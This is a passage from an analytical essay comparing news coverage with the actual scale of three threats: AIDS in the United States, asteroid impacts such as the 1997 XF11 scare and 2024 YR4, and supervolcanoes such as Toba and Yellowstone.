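AIDS destroys the immune system, and until the mid-1990s it killed nearly everyone who developed it. The virus that causes it, HIV, spreads through sex, shared needles and infected blood, and from mothers to babies. The first medical report appeared in June 1981, two years before *The Day After*. Science Musings (1987) likened AIDS to the Black Death, and by then the US Surgeon General, C. Everett Koop, had called it the biggest threat to health the country had ever faced. Unlike a nuclear war, AIDS killed people every year and officials counted the deaths, so coverage can be compared directly with the size of the threat. In the United States, coverage peaked eight years before deaths did.

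### Coverage and deaths, 1981 to 2002

The longest count of American coverage is *AIDS at 21* (2004), by the Kaiser Family Foundation, a health charity, and a polling firm. They tracked seven newspapers and the evening news on three television networks for 22 years, found more than 41,000 stories and analysed a sample of over 9,000. A newspaper story generally counted only if at least half of it was about HIV or AIDS. The yearly total peaked at over 5,000 in 1987 and fell below 1,000 in 2002.

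*AIDS and the News Media* (Nelkin, 1991) gives annual figures for The New York Times before the peak. The diagnoses and deaths in the table below are for people aged 13 and over and come from *AIDS cases and deaths, by year and age group, through December 1999*. For 2002, the table instead uses the yearly averages for 1999 to 2008 in *HIV Surveillance*, published by the Centers for Disease Control (CDC), the federal agency that tracks epidemics.

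| Year | New York Times stories | Stories in Kaiser's ten outlets | New AIDS diagnoses | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1982 | 6 | – | 1,170 | 453 |
| 1983 | 126 | – | 3,076 | 1,482 |
| 1984 | 70 | – | 6,240 | 3,466 |
| 1985 | 375 | – | 11,776 | 6,878 |
| 1986 | 356 | – | 19,032 | 11,987 |
| 1987 | – | over 5,000 | 28,564 | 16,162 |
| 1995 | – | – | 68,505 | 49,456 |
| 1997 | – | 1,404 | 47,149 | 20,736 |
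| 2002 | – | 913 | about 38,300 | about 17,500 |

In 1987 the ten outlets ran roughly one story for every three people with AIDS who died, compared with one for every fifteen in 1997. Coverage fell by more than 70% between those years, although deaths in 1995 were three times the 1987 number and deaths in 1997 were still 28% above it.

The real decline was probably steeper than these totals show. The databases did not include USA Today until 1989, so its stories add to the later totals but not to the 1987 peak. Deaths are a more reliable measure of the epidemic than diagnoses, because the CDC broadened its definition of AIDS in 1993. By either measure, coverage began to fall years before the epidemic did.

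### The first four years

Editors at national newspapers showed little interest in AIDS at first. Nelkin reports that The New York Times did not publish a 1981 article on AIDS by its medical reporter, Lawrence Altman, and that an editor at The Wall Street Journal turned down a piece by an established science writer early in 1982. The San Francisco Chronicle, in a city where gay residents had political influence, hired a full-time AIDS reporter that year. In 1983 The New York Times did not cover an AIDS benefit at the circus in Madison Square Garden that drew 18,000 people, and critics called this "the greatest blackout on earth".

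The communication researchers Everett Rogers, James Dearing and Soonbum Chang tracked AIDS coverage month by month from June 1981 to December 1988 in The New York Times, The Washington Post, the Los Angeles Times and the three networks' evening news. They counted 6,694 stories, only 59 of them from the first 23 months.

Coverage first jumped in May 1983, largely because of a false alarm. Anthony Fauci, a government scientist, suggested in a medical journal that AIDS might spread through routine close contact within a household. The New York Times ran 21 articles that month and 29 in July. Scientists then reassured the public, and in September the newspaper ran six. Editors apparently began to treat AIDS as important when it seemed to threaten their own readers. More solid findings, such as the identification of the virus in 1984 and a blood test in January 1985, prompted no comparable rise.

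### Rock Hudson, Ryan White and Magic Johnson

On 25 July 1985, a hospital in Paris disclosed that the film star Rock Hudson had AIDS. Hudson had played conventionally masculine roles, and most Americans had not known he was gay. A month later, journalists began covering the case of Ryan White, a 13-year-old haemophiliac in Indiana whose school had barred him because he had AIDS. The six outlets averaged 14 AIDS stories a month before July 1985 and 143 a month over the next three and a half years.

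Few of the additional stories were about Hudson or White. Rogers, Dearing and Chang found 74 about Hudson and 117 about White in the second half of 1985, together about 3% of all the stories they counted. They argue that the two cases changed what AIDS meant to journalists, who had thought of it mainly as a story about gay men and science. Hudson's illness was a signal event that suggested to many people that anyone might be in danger, although it revealed nothing new about how the virus spread.

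They also argue that White mattered more than Hudson, but this claim is less certain. In the Kaiser Family Foundation's sample, Hudson accounted for 7% of AIDS stories in 1985, and White for no more than 3% in any year. The two studies covered different newspapers and may have classified stories about schools differently. Since the cases came only a month apart, monthly totals can't separate their effects.

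Coverage rose again in February 1987, when a federal health official recommended widespread HIV testing, including for everyone applying for a marriage licence. Disputes followed over privacy, insurance, sex education and condom advertisements. President Reagan gave his first speech on AIDS that May. The six outlets now averaged 168 stories a month.

The basketball player Magic Johnson announced in November 1991 that he was HIV-positive. The Kaiser Family Foundation's *Covering the Epidemic* (1996), an earlier study of eight outlets, found 259 AIDS stories that week, compared with about 30 in a typical week. His announcement accounted for 3% of all AIDS coverage from 1981 to 2002, more than any other news event. But it only interrupted the decline in coverage. By 1991 every newspaper already covered AIDS, so another famous patient could not bring it to editors' attention as Hudson had.

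Journalists came to rely more on celebrities. In typical weeks in 1989, celebrities or other public figures were the main newsmakers in 5% of AIDS stories, and scientists and doctors in 29%. By 1995, the figures were 25% and 14%.

### What predicted the coverage

Rogers, Dearing and Chang also tried to work out what influenced what. They compiled five monthly series:

- news stories about AIDS
- articles about it in four scientific and medical journals
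- questions about it in national opinion polls
- federal spending on it
- newly reported cases

They then tested pairs of series for "Granger causality". One series Granger-causes a second if its past values improve a forecast based on the second's own past values. This is weaker than ordinary causation, since something else could drive both series.

Coverage and cases rose together over the whole period, with a correlation of +0.73. But when the researchers removed the long-term trends, higher case numbers mostly predicted lower coverage in later months. They concluded that the severity of the epidemic had little influence on the attention it received.

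The relationships also changed over time. In the first two years, journal articles predicted news coverage, which makes sense because many early stories were rewrites of scientific reports. Coverage also predicted the number of reported cases, probably because publicity led more doctors to recognise and report the disease. From mid-1983 to mid-1985, coverage predicted how many questions pollsters asked. Over the next year and a half, polls and coverage predicted each other. News organisations had sponsored 68 of the 110 polls, so they were partly reporting on surveys they had paid for.

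The results on government spending are the weakest. News coverage explained only an additional 0.5% of the variation in federal AIDS spending over the whole period, but 6.4% after January 1987. The researchers had only annual budgets, so they divided each by 12 to get monthly figures. This made the series so regular that past values explained 98% of its variation, which left almost nothing for coverage to explain. The separate periods were also short, at 19 to 26 months each. The researchers chose which time lags to test by looking for strong correlations, so some of the links may be due to chance.

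No monthly measure of public opinion was available, but the existing polls fit the idea of agenda setting well. The share of Americans naming AIDS as the country's most important health problem was 31% in late 1985 and 33% in late 1986. It reached 70% in April 1987, just after the sharp rise in coverage. People also became better informed. Between 1985 and 1987, the proportion who thought a sneeze could transmit HIV fell from 22% to 11%.

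### The forecast of a heterosexual epidemic

Much of the coverage around the peak concerned a prediction that AIDS would spread among heterosexuals in rich countries. In 1987 Oprah Winfrey told viewers that research projected that "one in five heterosexuals could be dead from AIDS" within three years. Gray, in *What Ever Happened to AIDS and Straight Men?*, puts that at nearly 44 million people. The forecast was implausible even then, because Health Secretary Otis Bowen estimated that October that only 1.5 million Americans had the virus, according to the Los Angeles Times' *The Nation* (1987). From 1988 through 1990, about 80,000 American adults and adolescents with AIDS died, most of them gay men or people who injected drugs.

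Few scientists went as far as Winfrey, but the underlying worry was reasonable. In Haiti and many African countries, HIV was infecting women and men in similar numbers, and some CDC scientists thought the same might happen in the United States. Magazines left out this uncertainty, and *Life* announced that "no one is safe from AIDS".

The CDC then adopted a similar message for its own reasons. Amanda Bennett and Anita Sharpe reconstructed the decision in a 1996 Wall Street Journal article, available in The Pulitzer Prizes' *The Wall Street Journal, by Staff*. By 1987 CDC officials had a fairly clear idea of who was in danger. A study nearing completion put the risk from one heterosexual encounter without a condom at one in five million if the partner was outside the high-risk groups. The risk was as high as one in 50 for anal sex with an infected partner or an injection with a contaminated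 needle. These figures show how uneven the danger was, though they are not directly comparable, because most partners in the first case would not have had HIV.

The CDC had tried to address the people most at risk. The Reagan White House objected to messages that promoted condoms, television networks refused to broadcast them, and politicians blocked campaigns aimed at gay men. Officials also wanted to reduce discrimination, and they feared that the public would not pay for research into a disease it associated with gay men and drug users. In the autumn of 1987 the CDC launched a campaign built around people with AIDS. One advertisement showed a Baptist minister's son saying, "If I can get AIDS, anyone can," but did not mention that he was gay.

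Bennett and Sharpe report that the share of Americans who thought AIDS was likely to become an epidemic rose from 51% in 1987 to 69% in 1988, after the campaign began. The campaign may have contributed, but it can't have started the alarm, because coverage had jumped in February 1987 and by April most Americans already considered AIDS the country's leading health problem.

The general epidemic did not happen. *Estimated numbers of diagnosed cases of AIDS* attributes 2.5% of cases among white American men through 2002 (8,222 of 329,692) to heterosexual contact. In a talk covered by the Minnesota Daily, the sociologist Edward Laumann explained that most heterosexuals had no sexual contact with the groups in which infection was common. Britain's epidemic also stayed relatively small. *HIV stigma in UK press reporting* gives an estimate of 103,800 people living with HIV there, disproportionately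 gay and bisexual men.

Some sceptics understated the risk to heterosexuals. In December 1985 *Discover* called them "virtually risk free", a judgement the magazine later described as misguided or misleading. Heterosexual transmission was a serious danger in some poor American neighbourhoods, especially for women whose partners injected drugs. *The AIDS myth that will not die*, an Australian article, put the risk of infection from one heterosexual encounter at one in 5 billion, a thousandth of the figure in the American study.

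### The epidemic in southern Africa

In southern Africa HIV did spread widely through sex between men and women. By 2000 roughly one South African adult in five had the virus. American news organisations had barely covered the epidemic there. In the Kaiser Family Foundation's count, AIDS in Africa never accounted for more than 3% of a year's AIDS stories before 1999. The share rose to 14% in 2000, when campaigners and governments were arguing about the price of drugs. In 2002 it was 11%, which was only about 100 stories across ten outlets.

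Between 1997 and 2002, the number of stories with any international perspective more than doubled, from 177 to 386, while the number with a purely American perspective fell from 1,227 to 527. Television changed most, and from 2000 to 2002, 62% of broadcast stories had some international perspective, compared with 40% of newspaper stories.

The earlier neglect may have affected people's sense of the epidemic's scale. In late 1995, 51% of Americans overestimated the American share of the world's AIDS cases, and the Kaiser Family Foundation suggested that a lack of foreign stories might be partly responsible. Only 4% of the stories in its sample came from outside the United States. The survey did not test whether people who followed the news more closely made larger errors, so this explanation is a guess. AIDS has killed about 32 million people worldwide, while the United States had recorded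 fewer than half a million deaths by the end of 2002.

### Neglect and exaggeration

Critics have accused the press both of ignoring AIDS while gay men were dying and of later exaggerating the danger to everyone else. The main evidence for neglect is the sparse coverage before 1985, but critics also object to how journalists portrayed the people affected. Nelkin describes articles that dwelt on promiscuity and blame. After news reports in 1983 linked Haitians with AIDS, some Haitians in the United States lost their jobs. In a 1987 Gallup poll, 43% of Americans called AIDS a punishment for moral decline, and 25% thought employers should be able to fire people who had it. Journalists often repeated the language of public officials, Nelkin notes, and they didn't invent these attitudes.

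Television could be especially harsh. In 1986 the documentary series *Frontline* followed Fabian Bridges, a homeless Black gay man with AIDS, and described him as a prostitute who refused to stop having sex. The American Archive of Public Broadcasting's *The HIV/AIDS Epidemic and Public Broadcasting* recounts that one of the film-makers later denied that Bridges was a prostitute and conceded that Bridges might have lied to the crew in return for money and housing.

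Greater coverage did little to correct the neglect. Gay men were the focus of no more than 5% of AIDS stories in any year from 1986 to 2002. From 2000 to 2002, African Americans were the focus of 2% of stories, although they made up the majority of new infections.

The evidence for exaggeration is also strong. It includes the forecasts themselves and the prominent coverage journalists gave to very unusual cases. Kimberly Bergalis became famous as one of six patients who apparently caught HIV from a Florida dentist. By 1996, the CDC had tested thousands of patients of other infected doctors and dentists and found no other American health professional who had passed on the virus. *Misreporting the AIDS Story*, in The Wilson Quarterly, summarises David Boldt's view that some journalists were credulous, while others wanted front-page stories or feared criticism. A few reporters pointed out that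 the threat to heterosexuals was exaggerated, and colleagues attacked them for it.

The two criticisms are compatible because in both periods editors judged the importance of AIDS largely by whether it endangered middle-class heterosexual readers. They gave it too little coverage until they thought those readers were at risk, and then made their coverage too alarming.

It is harder to say whether the exaggeration did harm. Federal spending on AIDS research rose from $341 million in 1987 to $655 million in 1988, and supporters of the CDC campaign credited it with helping. John Ward, who ran the CDC's tracking of AIDS cases, saw little downside in slightly exaggerating the risk if it persuaded people to use condoms. But the money often did not reach the people most at risk. Gay men and people who injected drugs accounted for 83% of reported cases in 1996, yet the federal prevention budget had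 no specific allocation for gay and bisexual men, and the government would not fund needle exchanges. In a 1990 survey of about 50 groups that received CDC money, fewer than 10% mentioned gay men among the people they served. Political opposition to programmes for these groups was already strong before 1987, so the misleading message was probably not the only cause.

### Why coverage declined

Coverage peaked nine years before a combination of three drugs transformed the disease in 1996, so better treatment can't explain why the decline began. In an early test of one combination, doctors could no longer detect the virus in 24 of 26 patients after four months. Deaths fell by 58% between 1995 and 1997. The new drugs briefly increased coverage, but treatment may help explain why it kept falling afterwards, when AIDS had become a chronic illness for many Americans.

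Lack of novelty is a better explanation for the earlier years. Rogers, Dearing and Chang sorted their stories into 13 topics, such as children with AIDS, medical research and government policy. As one topic faded, another tended to replace it. Each rose and fell much as Anthony Downs's issue-attention cycle suggests, while AIDS as a whole stayed in the news for years. By the 1990s there were fewer new angles, and coverage depended increasingly on scheduled events. In months with an international AIDS conference, it averaged 48% above the year's monthly average. AIDS probably also became less newsworthy because the expected heterosexual epidemic did not appear, though neither study tested this.

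The evidence that audiences grew tired is weaker. Through 1997, Americans still named AIDS more often than any other condition as the country's most urgent health problem, although coverage had already fallen by more than 70%. The share naming it fell from 68% in 1987 to 17% in 2002, but at first more slowly than coverage did. Editors are more likely than audiences to have tired of AIDS early, and journalists complained that they struggled to get stories accepted.

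Some of the decline may also reflect how the foundation counted stories. In 1987, 69% of stories that mentioned AIDS were mainly about it. By 1994 only 30% were, as journalists increasingly mentioned it alongside problems such as crime and homelessness. A rule that requires half of a story to be about AIDS would exclude most of these passing references. But the rule would not explain the drop in reporting on prevention. The share of AIDS stories with any information on subjects such as transmission or testing fell from 48% in 1981–1986 to 30% in 2000–2002. In 2002 new AIDS diagnoses rose by 2.2%, the first increase since 1993.

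## Asteroid impacts and supervolcanoes

A large asteroid or a very large volcanic eruption could darken the sky around the world and ruin harvests. Neither has happened in recorded history on a scale that could end civilisation, so there are no yearly death counts to compare with the coverage, as there were for AIDS. Scientists use craters, ice cores and telescope surveys to estimate the danger. Eruptions appear to be more likely, but asteroids have had bigger films and have a formal international warning system. Asteroid news is usually about an object that might hit Earth on a particular date, while much of the volcano news is about Yellowstone National Park in the western United States.

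### From the dinosaurs to Jupiter

In 1980 the physicist Luis Alvarez, the geologist Walter Alvarez and two colleagues proposed that an asteroid had wiped out the dinosaurs. They had found a thin layer of clay of the right age that was rich in iridium, a metal rare in the Earth's crust but more common in asteroids. They argued that dust from the impact had blocked sunlight and stopped plants from growing. Similar reasoning soon led to the theory of nuclear winter. Nobody could point to a crater in 1980, as spiked's *Rocking our world?* (2002) notes, but in 1991 geologists identified one beneath Mexico's Yucatán Peninsula. The asteroid was about 10 km wide.

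An asteroid need be only about 1.5 km across to threaten civilisation, according to Carl Sagan and the astronomer Steven Ostro (1994). An asteroid of that size would release as much energy as 100,000 megatons of TNT, end agriculture and probably kill more than a billion people. In *The Asteroid Impact Scare of Mid-March 1998*, the asteroid scientist Clark Chapman (1998) gives the chance of such an impact as about 1 in 300,000 per year.

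In the early 1990s people still laughed at the subject of asteroid impacts, and Chapman thinks a "giggle factor" in news reports may have scared NASA away from it. The first prominent alarm came in 1992, when Brian Marsden told a reporter that comet Swift-Tuttle had a 1-in-10,000 chance of hitting the Earth early in the 22nd century. Marsden ran the Minor Planet Center, the international clearing house for asteroid observations. Don Yeomans of the Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL), a NASA centre, showed that the Earth was safe. *Newsweek* ran a cover story about their argument called "Doomsday Science".

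In July 1994 astronomers watched fragments of comet Shoemaker-Levy 9 hit Jupiter and leave hot spots as large as the Earth. The physicist and novelist Gregory Benford, in *The Big Wham*, thought the spectacle had resonated with the public. Mike Davis, in *Cosmic Dancers on History's Stage*, calls 1994 "something of a watershed in public awareness" and reports that Congress fast-tracked a study of how to detect threatening objects. The collision gave people pictures of an impact, though it did not make one on the Earth any more likely.

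### The 1997 XF11 scare

Jim Scotti discovered asteroid 1997 XF11 from Kitt Peak, Arizona, on 6 December 1997. It was one or two kilometres wide, about the size that could threaten civilisation. The first two months of observations suggested that it would miss the Earth by 500,000 miles in October 2028, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Close Encounters Of the Asteroid Kind*. When Marsden added observations from early March, the calculated miss distance fell to about 30,000 miles.

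According to Chapman (1999) in *The Asteroid/Comet Impact Hazard*, Marsden sent astronomers a circular on 11 March 1998 without checking with outside colleagues. The circular described a pass closer than the Moon as "virtually certain", and an accompanying sheet for journalists added that a collision was unlikely but "not entirely out of the question". The story was on television that evening and in banner headlines around the world the next day.

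Marsden had not given odds of an impact, so other astronomers estimated them. They treated the asteroid's possible positions as a circle around the predicted one and compared its area with the Earth's, which gave a chance of at least 0.1%. But the possible positions formed something close to a line, more than 1,000 times as long as it was wide, and the line missed the Earth altogether. Yeomans and a JPL colleague, Paul Chodas, worked this out, and five hours after the circular Yeomans e-mailed colleagues that the probability was zero.

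Marsden nevertheless told reporters the next day that the asteroid might hit. That afternoon, JPL astronomers reported finding the asteroid in photographs from 1990, which put the miss at about 960,000 km, two and a half times the distance to the Moon. Marsden then withdrew the warning, and the *New York Post* ran the headline "Kiss Your Asteroid Goodbye!"

Many journalists concluded that the old photographs had ruled out an impact in 2028. Chapman calls this a myth, because observations available by late December were already enough to rule it out, though nobody had done the calculation. Chapman took part in the dispute and is very critical of Marsden, but on this point JPL's *Asteroid Will Miss Earth by "Comfortable Distance" in 2028* (1998), issued on 12 March, gives the same account. It reports that Yeomans and Chodas had calculated a zero probability of impact before anyone found the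 photographs.

Marsden later pointed out that in 2028 the asteroid might instead have passed through a "keyhole", a small region of space where the Earth's gravity would bend its path towards a collision in 2037 or 2040. Chodas agreed that the March data had allowed about a 1-in-100,000 chance of this. But Chapman replied that an undiscovered asteroid of similar size was about as likely to hit in any single year, so the keyholes were no reason for a hurried announcement.

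Chapman mostly doesn't blame journalists for the scare, though critics often do in such cases, because Marsden was as official a source as anyone in the world and a possible collision with a mile-wide asteroid deserved a headline. Reporters had received wrong information, and they corrected it quickly once astronomers agreed.

### *Deep Impact* and *Armageddon*

Two films about impacts followed within four months. In *Deep Impact*, released in May 1998, a comet heads for the Earth and governments choose who will shelter underground. In *Armageddon*, released in July, oil drillers plant a nuclear bomb inside an asteroid the size of Texas, though the largest asteroid known to approach the Earth is less than 40 km across. Both films were in production before the scare. One reporter looked hard for a connection between Marsden and the producers of *Deep Impact*, but there was none.

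Chapman says the hazard became a "common cultural touchstone", largely because of the March scare and the two films. This is plausible, but the events came too close together to separate their effects, and Chapman cites no surveys. The best evidence in the case study is that, after the scare, asteroid impacts became the second most common subject of public messages to the head of NASA, behind the "Face on Mars", a hill that looks like a face in one photograph.

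The scare also affected policy, as a signal event often does. In May 1998 a NASA official told Congress that the agency would find 90% of the near-Earth asteroids larger than 1 km by 2009. NASA said it had doubled its spending on the search from about $1.5 million a year. Chapman thought the spending needed to double again.

### The Torino scale

Astronomers also wanted a better way to tell the public how seriously to take a prediction. Richard Binzel of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) had been proposing a numerical hazard index for several years, and a workshop in Turin adopted a revised version in June 1999. The Torino scale runs from 0 to 10 and combines the probability of an impact with its energy, so a small object that is fairly likely to hit can rank the same as a larger one that is less likely to.

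Nearly all newly discovered asteroids rate 0 or 1 on the Torino scale. Binzel's *The Torino Impact Hazard Scale* (2000) reserves levels 8 to 10 for collisions that are more than 99% certain. Level 8 means local destruction, level 9 regional devastation, and level 10 a global climatic catastrophe that could threaten civilisation. Level 10 impacts happen once in 100,000 years or less often, according to LSU Law's copy of the scale.

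Binzel compared the scale to the one for earthquakes. He told MIT News that Californians would shrug at a forecast of magnitude 1 but not at a 6, and that people could learn to treat asteroids the same way. He hoped this would prevent another episode like 1997 XF11. But a rating will still be wrong if the odds behind it are wrong. Using the mistaken odds of 0.1%, he had rated 1997 XF11 at 3.5 on an earlier five-point version, higher than he had expected any object to score.

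The Torino scale soon had problems. In July 2002 many news organisations announced that asteroid 2002 NT7 might hit the Earth within a few decades. The asteroid was near the boundary between 0 and 1 on the scale. Some journalists instead emphasised that it was the first object to score above zero on a second scale, which astronomers had devised for technical work. Brendan Mulligan and Chapman, in *Communicating about Cosmic Catastrophes*, compare this to calling a plane crash in 2001 the worst transport disaster of the century.

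Some critics noticed that level 1 of the Torino scale called for careful monitoring, an instruction meant for astronomers that the public could easily misread. Others said the scale was frightening people. Binzel acknowledged in Universe Today's *Torino Scale Revised* that this was "the opposite of what was intended". In 2005 astronomers kept the calculations but rewrote the descriptions, and level 1 is now called "normal".

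Saying less in public about a possible impact also has risks. In March 1999 Andrea Milani of the University of Pisa calculated that asteroid 1999 AN10 had a roughly one-in-a-billion chance of hitting the Earth several decades later. Milani asked colleagues to check the work, then posted it online without an announcement. The moderator of an internet newsletter found the paper and alleged a cover-up, and newspapers around the world reported the story anyway.

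### How the odds for 2024 YR4 rose and fell

A telescope in Chile discovered asteroid 2024 YR4 on 27 December 2024. Astronomers soon found it had a small chance of hitting Earth on 22 December 2032. It was about 60 m wide, so it could have wrecked a city but posed no threat to civilisation. On 27 January 2025 the odds passed 1%, and two days later the International Asteroid Warning Network sent the United Nations its first formal warning, according to Space Daily's *On January 27, 2025, asteroid 2024 YR4 crossed the 1% impact-probability threshold* (2026).

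The figures below are NASA's, mainly from *Latest Calculations Conclude Asteroid 2024 YR4 Now Poses No Significant Threat* (2025). The date of the 2.3% estimate comes from The Washington Times (2025).

| Date | Chance of hitting the Earth | Chance of hitting the Moon |
|---|---|---|
| 7 February 2025 | 2.3% | – |
| 18 February 2025 | 3.1% | – |
| 19 February 2025 | 1.5% | 0.8% |
| 20 February 2025 | 0.28% | 1% |
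| 24 February 2025 | 0.004% | 1.7% |
| Before the observations of February 2026 | – | 4.3% |
| 5 March 2026 | – | ruled out |

The 3.1% was the highest probability NASA had ever recorded for an object of that size or larger. The European Space Agency's (ESA) own estimate peaked at 2.8%. To anyone following the news, the danger seemed to grow for about a month, and then it vanished within a week. ESA's *Asteroid 2024 YR4 no longer poses significant impact risk* (2025) explains that this pattern is well understood.

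A simplified example shows why. Suppose an asteroid will cross the Earth's orbit on a known date, and its possible positions on that date are spread evenly along a line. If the Earth, which is about 13,000 km across, lies on the line, the chance of an impact is 13,000 km divided by the line's length. Suppose also that the asteroid will pass 200,000 km to the right of the Earth, but nobody knows this yet. Each round of observations shortens the line.

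| Round | Where the asteroid could be, relative to the Earth | Length of line | Chance of impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500,000 km left to 800,000 km right | 1,300,000 km | 1% |
| 2 | 200,000 km left to 450,000 km right | 650,000 km | 2% |
| 3 | 50,000 km left to 275,000 km right | 325,000 km | 4% |
| 4 | 120,000 km right to 280,000 km right | 160,000 km | 0% |

The asteroid's path is the same throughout. The odds double in the second and third rounds because the Earth takes up a larger share of a shorter line. They drop to zero in the fourth because the Earth is no longer on the line.

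A rise in an asteroid's impact odds from 1% to 2% to 4% does not predict that they will reach 8% next. At 4%, the asteroid still has a 96% chance of missing. If astronomers started with 100 asteroids, each with a 1% chance of impact, and halved the range of possible positions for each one, the Earth would fall outside about 50 of those ranges. The odds for the remaining asteroids would rise to 2%, and the average across all 100 would stay at 1%. Rising odds seem typical partly because asteroids that astronomers clear in the first round never make the news.

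The odds of a lunar impact then rose in the same way, because the Moon was still on the line after the Earth had dropped off and the line was getting shorter. By spring 2025 the asteroid was too faint for telescopes other than the James Webb Space Telescope, and the odds later stuck at 4.3%. James Webb observed it on 18 and 26 February 2026. On 5 March, NASA (2026) ruled out a lunar impact and predicted that the asteroid would pass 21,200 km from the Moon's surface. The full analysis, *JWST Observations of Asteroid 2024 YR4 Rule Out a 2032 Lunar Impact* (de Wit, Rivkin and colleagues, 2026), puts the distance from the Moon's centre at 22,900 km, give or take 800 km. AAS Nova's *Asteroid 2024 YR4 Won’t Hit the Moon, New JWST Observations Show* (2026) reports that the analysis also ruled out a collision with the Earth for the next 100 years.

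Some news outlets missed the correction. In June 2026 the Russian newspaper *Rossiyskaya Gazeta* carried a report by Artem Koshelenko (2026) in which an astronomer called 2024 YR4 the most dangerous asteroid for the Earth, while putting the odds of an impact at 0.0017%. On 28 September the Bangladeshi site bdnews24 published *Earth is in the clear, but 'city killer' asteroid could still hit the moon* (2026), almost seven months after NASA had ruled out a lunar impact.

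### Who made asteroids a threat

In *Colliding Worlds* (2007), Felicity Mellor, who studies science communication at Imperial College London, gives a sceptical account in which a small group of astronomers and planetary scientists actively promoted the idea that an asteroid could destroy civilisation. Despite concerns about weapons in space, they met repeatedly with scientists from the Strategic Defense Initiative, Reagan's missile-shield programme. Mellor thinks science fiction helped bring the two groups together. In the usual story, technology saves the Earth at the last moment, so once astronomers had described asteroids in those terms, completing the story required a weapon.

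In a later paper, *Negotiating uncertainty* (2010), Mellor argues that asteroid scientists relied on numerical risk estimates even when they were inapplicable or misleading. The scientists complained that the media undermined their authority, but journalists generally accepted their account of the danger.

Much of the history supports Mellor. The main search programme, Spaceguard, takes its name from Arthur C. Clarke's 1973 novel *Rendezvous with Rama*, as Clarke recalls in Times Higher Education's *The risk of raining stones*. Edward Teller, who helped invent the hydrogen bomb, lobbied for a defence system of orbiting lasers and nuclear weapons. Even Chapman, one of the scientists who publicised the hazard, wrote that the self-interest of astronomers and former Cold War weapons experts had distorted the projects they proposed. Some astronomers also defended Marsden's false alarm by arguing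 that publicity might bring them more money.

But the scientists had a strong case for at least the telescopes. A survey can replace a statistical estimate with a list of known orbits, though it can't change which asteroids will hit the Earth. In 1998, astronomers had found fewer than 10% of the roughly 2,000 asteroids that Chapman considered large enough to threaten civilisation. Chapman put the chance that one would hit within 30 years at 1 in 10,000. If a survey found 90% of them and none was on course for the Earth, the chance would fall to 1 in 100,000, because only the remaining 10% would be a concern. By 2011 NASA had found more than 90% of the near-Earth asteroids larger than 1 km, and none was on course to hit in the next century.

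Mellor's argument therefore explains why asteroids received so much attention better than it justifies rejecting the estimates. The militarised ending hasn't happened either. When NASA first tested asteroid deflection, in September 2022, it crashed an unarmed spacecraft into a small asteroid and changed its orbit. But the older idea of using weapons persists. Koshelenko reports that in September 2025 researchers considered a nuclear strike on the asteroid 2024 YR4, although the only remaining danger was to the Moon and to satellites that debris might hit.

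As surveys find more asteroids, they also find more that astronomers can't immediately rule out as threats, so media scares can become more common while the estimated danger falls. Binzel told Smithsonian magazine that objects the size of 2024 YR4 pass harmlessly near the Earth and Moon as often as a few times a year. He thinks that finding them should make people feel safer. In a 2023 Pew Research Center poll, 60% of Americans said that monitoring asteroids should be a top priority for NASA, compared with 12% for sending astronauts back to the Moon. The question was about spending priorities, so it doesn't measure how likely people think an impact is.

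### Volcanic winter and the Toba hypothesis

Sulphur dioxide causes volcanic winters. A powerful eruption carries the gas into the stratosphere, where it turns into tiny droplets of sulphuric acid that reflect sunlight for a year or more. Ash causes little lasting cooling because it falls out of the air within days or weeks. The 1991 eruption of Mount Pinatubo in the Philippines cooled the world by about 0.5°C. Tambora, in Indonesia, released much more sulphur in 1815. Crops failed in Europe and New England the next year, which people called the year without a summer.

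Volcanologists rank eruptions on a scale in which each step up represents about ten times as much erupted material. Pinatubo was a 6 and Tambora a 7. A supervolcano is a volcano that has had an eruption ranked 8, which releases more than 1,000 cubic kilometres of material. The scale doesn't measure sulphur, so an eruption's rank is only a rough guide to how much it will cool the climate.

About 74,000 years ago, Toba, on the Indonesian island of Sumatra, produced an eruption rated 8 on the Volcanic Explosivity Index. In 1992 Michael Rampino and Stephen Self estimated that it had cooled the world by 3 to 5°C for several years. Geneticists had found that people today are so genetically similar that their ancestors must once have been few, perhaps 10,000 adults of breeding age. In 1998 the anthropologist Stanley Ambrose connected the two findings. He proposed that Toba's volcanic winter killed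 most of the people then alive, leaving a "bottleneck" of survivors from whom everyone now descends.

Archaeologists have since found little sign of this. In southern India, Michael Petraglia and colleagues found similar stone tools above and below the Toba ash, which suggested that people had lived through the eruption. In 2013 researchers identified the ash in mud from the bottom of Lake Malawi and saw no evidence at that level of marked cooling in East Africa. In 2018 a team reported that people at Pinnacle Point, on the South African coast, had thrived through the eruption. A 2024 study of a site in Ethiopia found that people ate more fish as the climate became drier.

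The tools in India don't show how many people died, and a few sites can't represent a whole continent. Climate models also allow for severe cooling in parts of the Northern Hemisphere, with much milder effects further south. But a near-extinction should have left gaps in at least some of these records. The genetic evidence can also be explained without a catastrophe, since small groups leaving Africa would have carried only part of its genetic diversity. Toba was an enormous eruption, but most researchers now doubt that it nearly wiped out humanity.

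### Yellowstone on television

The BBC introduced many people to this subject with *Supervolcanoes*, a *Horizon* documentary broadcast in February 2000. It popularised the word "supervolcano" and presented the Toba bottleneck, then a fairly new hypothesis. Viewers also heard that Yellowstone had erupted about every 600,000 years, most recently 640,000 years ago, and that the next eruption was therefore overdue.

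In March 2005 the BBC went further with *Supervolcano*, a two-part drama in which Yellowstone erupts and buries much of the United States in ash. That year the US Geological Survey (USGS), which helps monitor the volcano, published a fact sheet with several partners on what Yellowstone was likely to do next. The most likely events were steam explosions and strong earthquakes. If magma reached the surface, it would probably produce a lava flow, the most recent of which was about 70,000 years ago.

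The USGS has had to repeat much of this ever since. From 2004, part of the ground at Yellowstone rose by up to 7 cm a year, which set off more speculation. The rise slowed and later reversed. In March 2014, a video of bison running along a road spread online with claims that they were fleeing an eruption. Park staff explained that running is normal behavior for bison. In July 2024, a steam explosion at Biscuit Basin wrecked a boardwalk and sent visitors running. The USGS said that hot water flashing into steam had caused the explosion and that magma had not moved.

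The USGS rejects the claim that Yellowstone is overdue for an eruption, because volcanoes don't erupt on a schedule. Even if they did, Yellowstone would not be due for almost another 100,000 years. Its three largest eruptions happened about 2.08 million, 1.3 million and 631,000 years ago, so the average interval is about 725,000 years. The USGS adds that an average of two intervals means very little.

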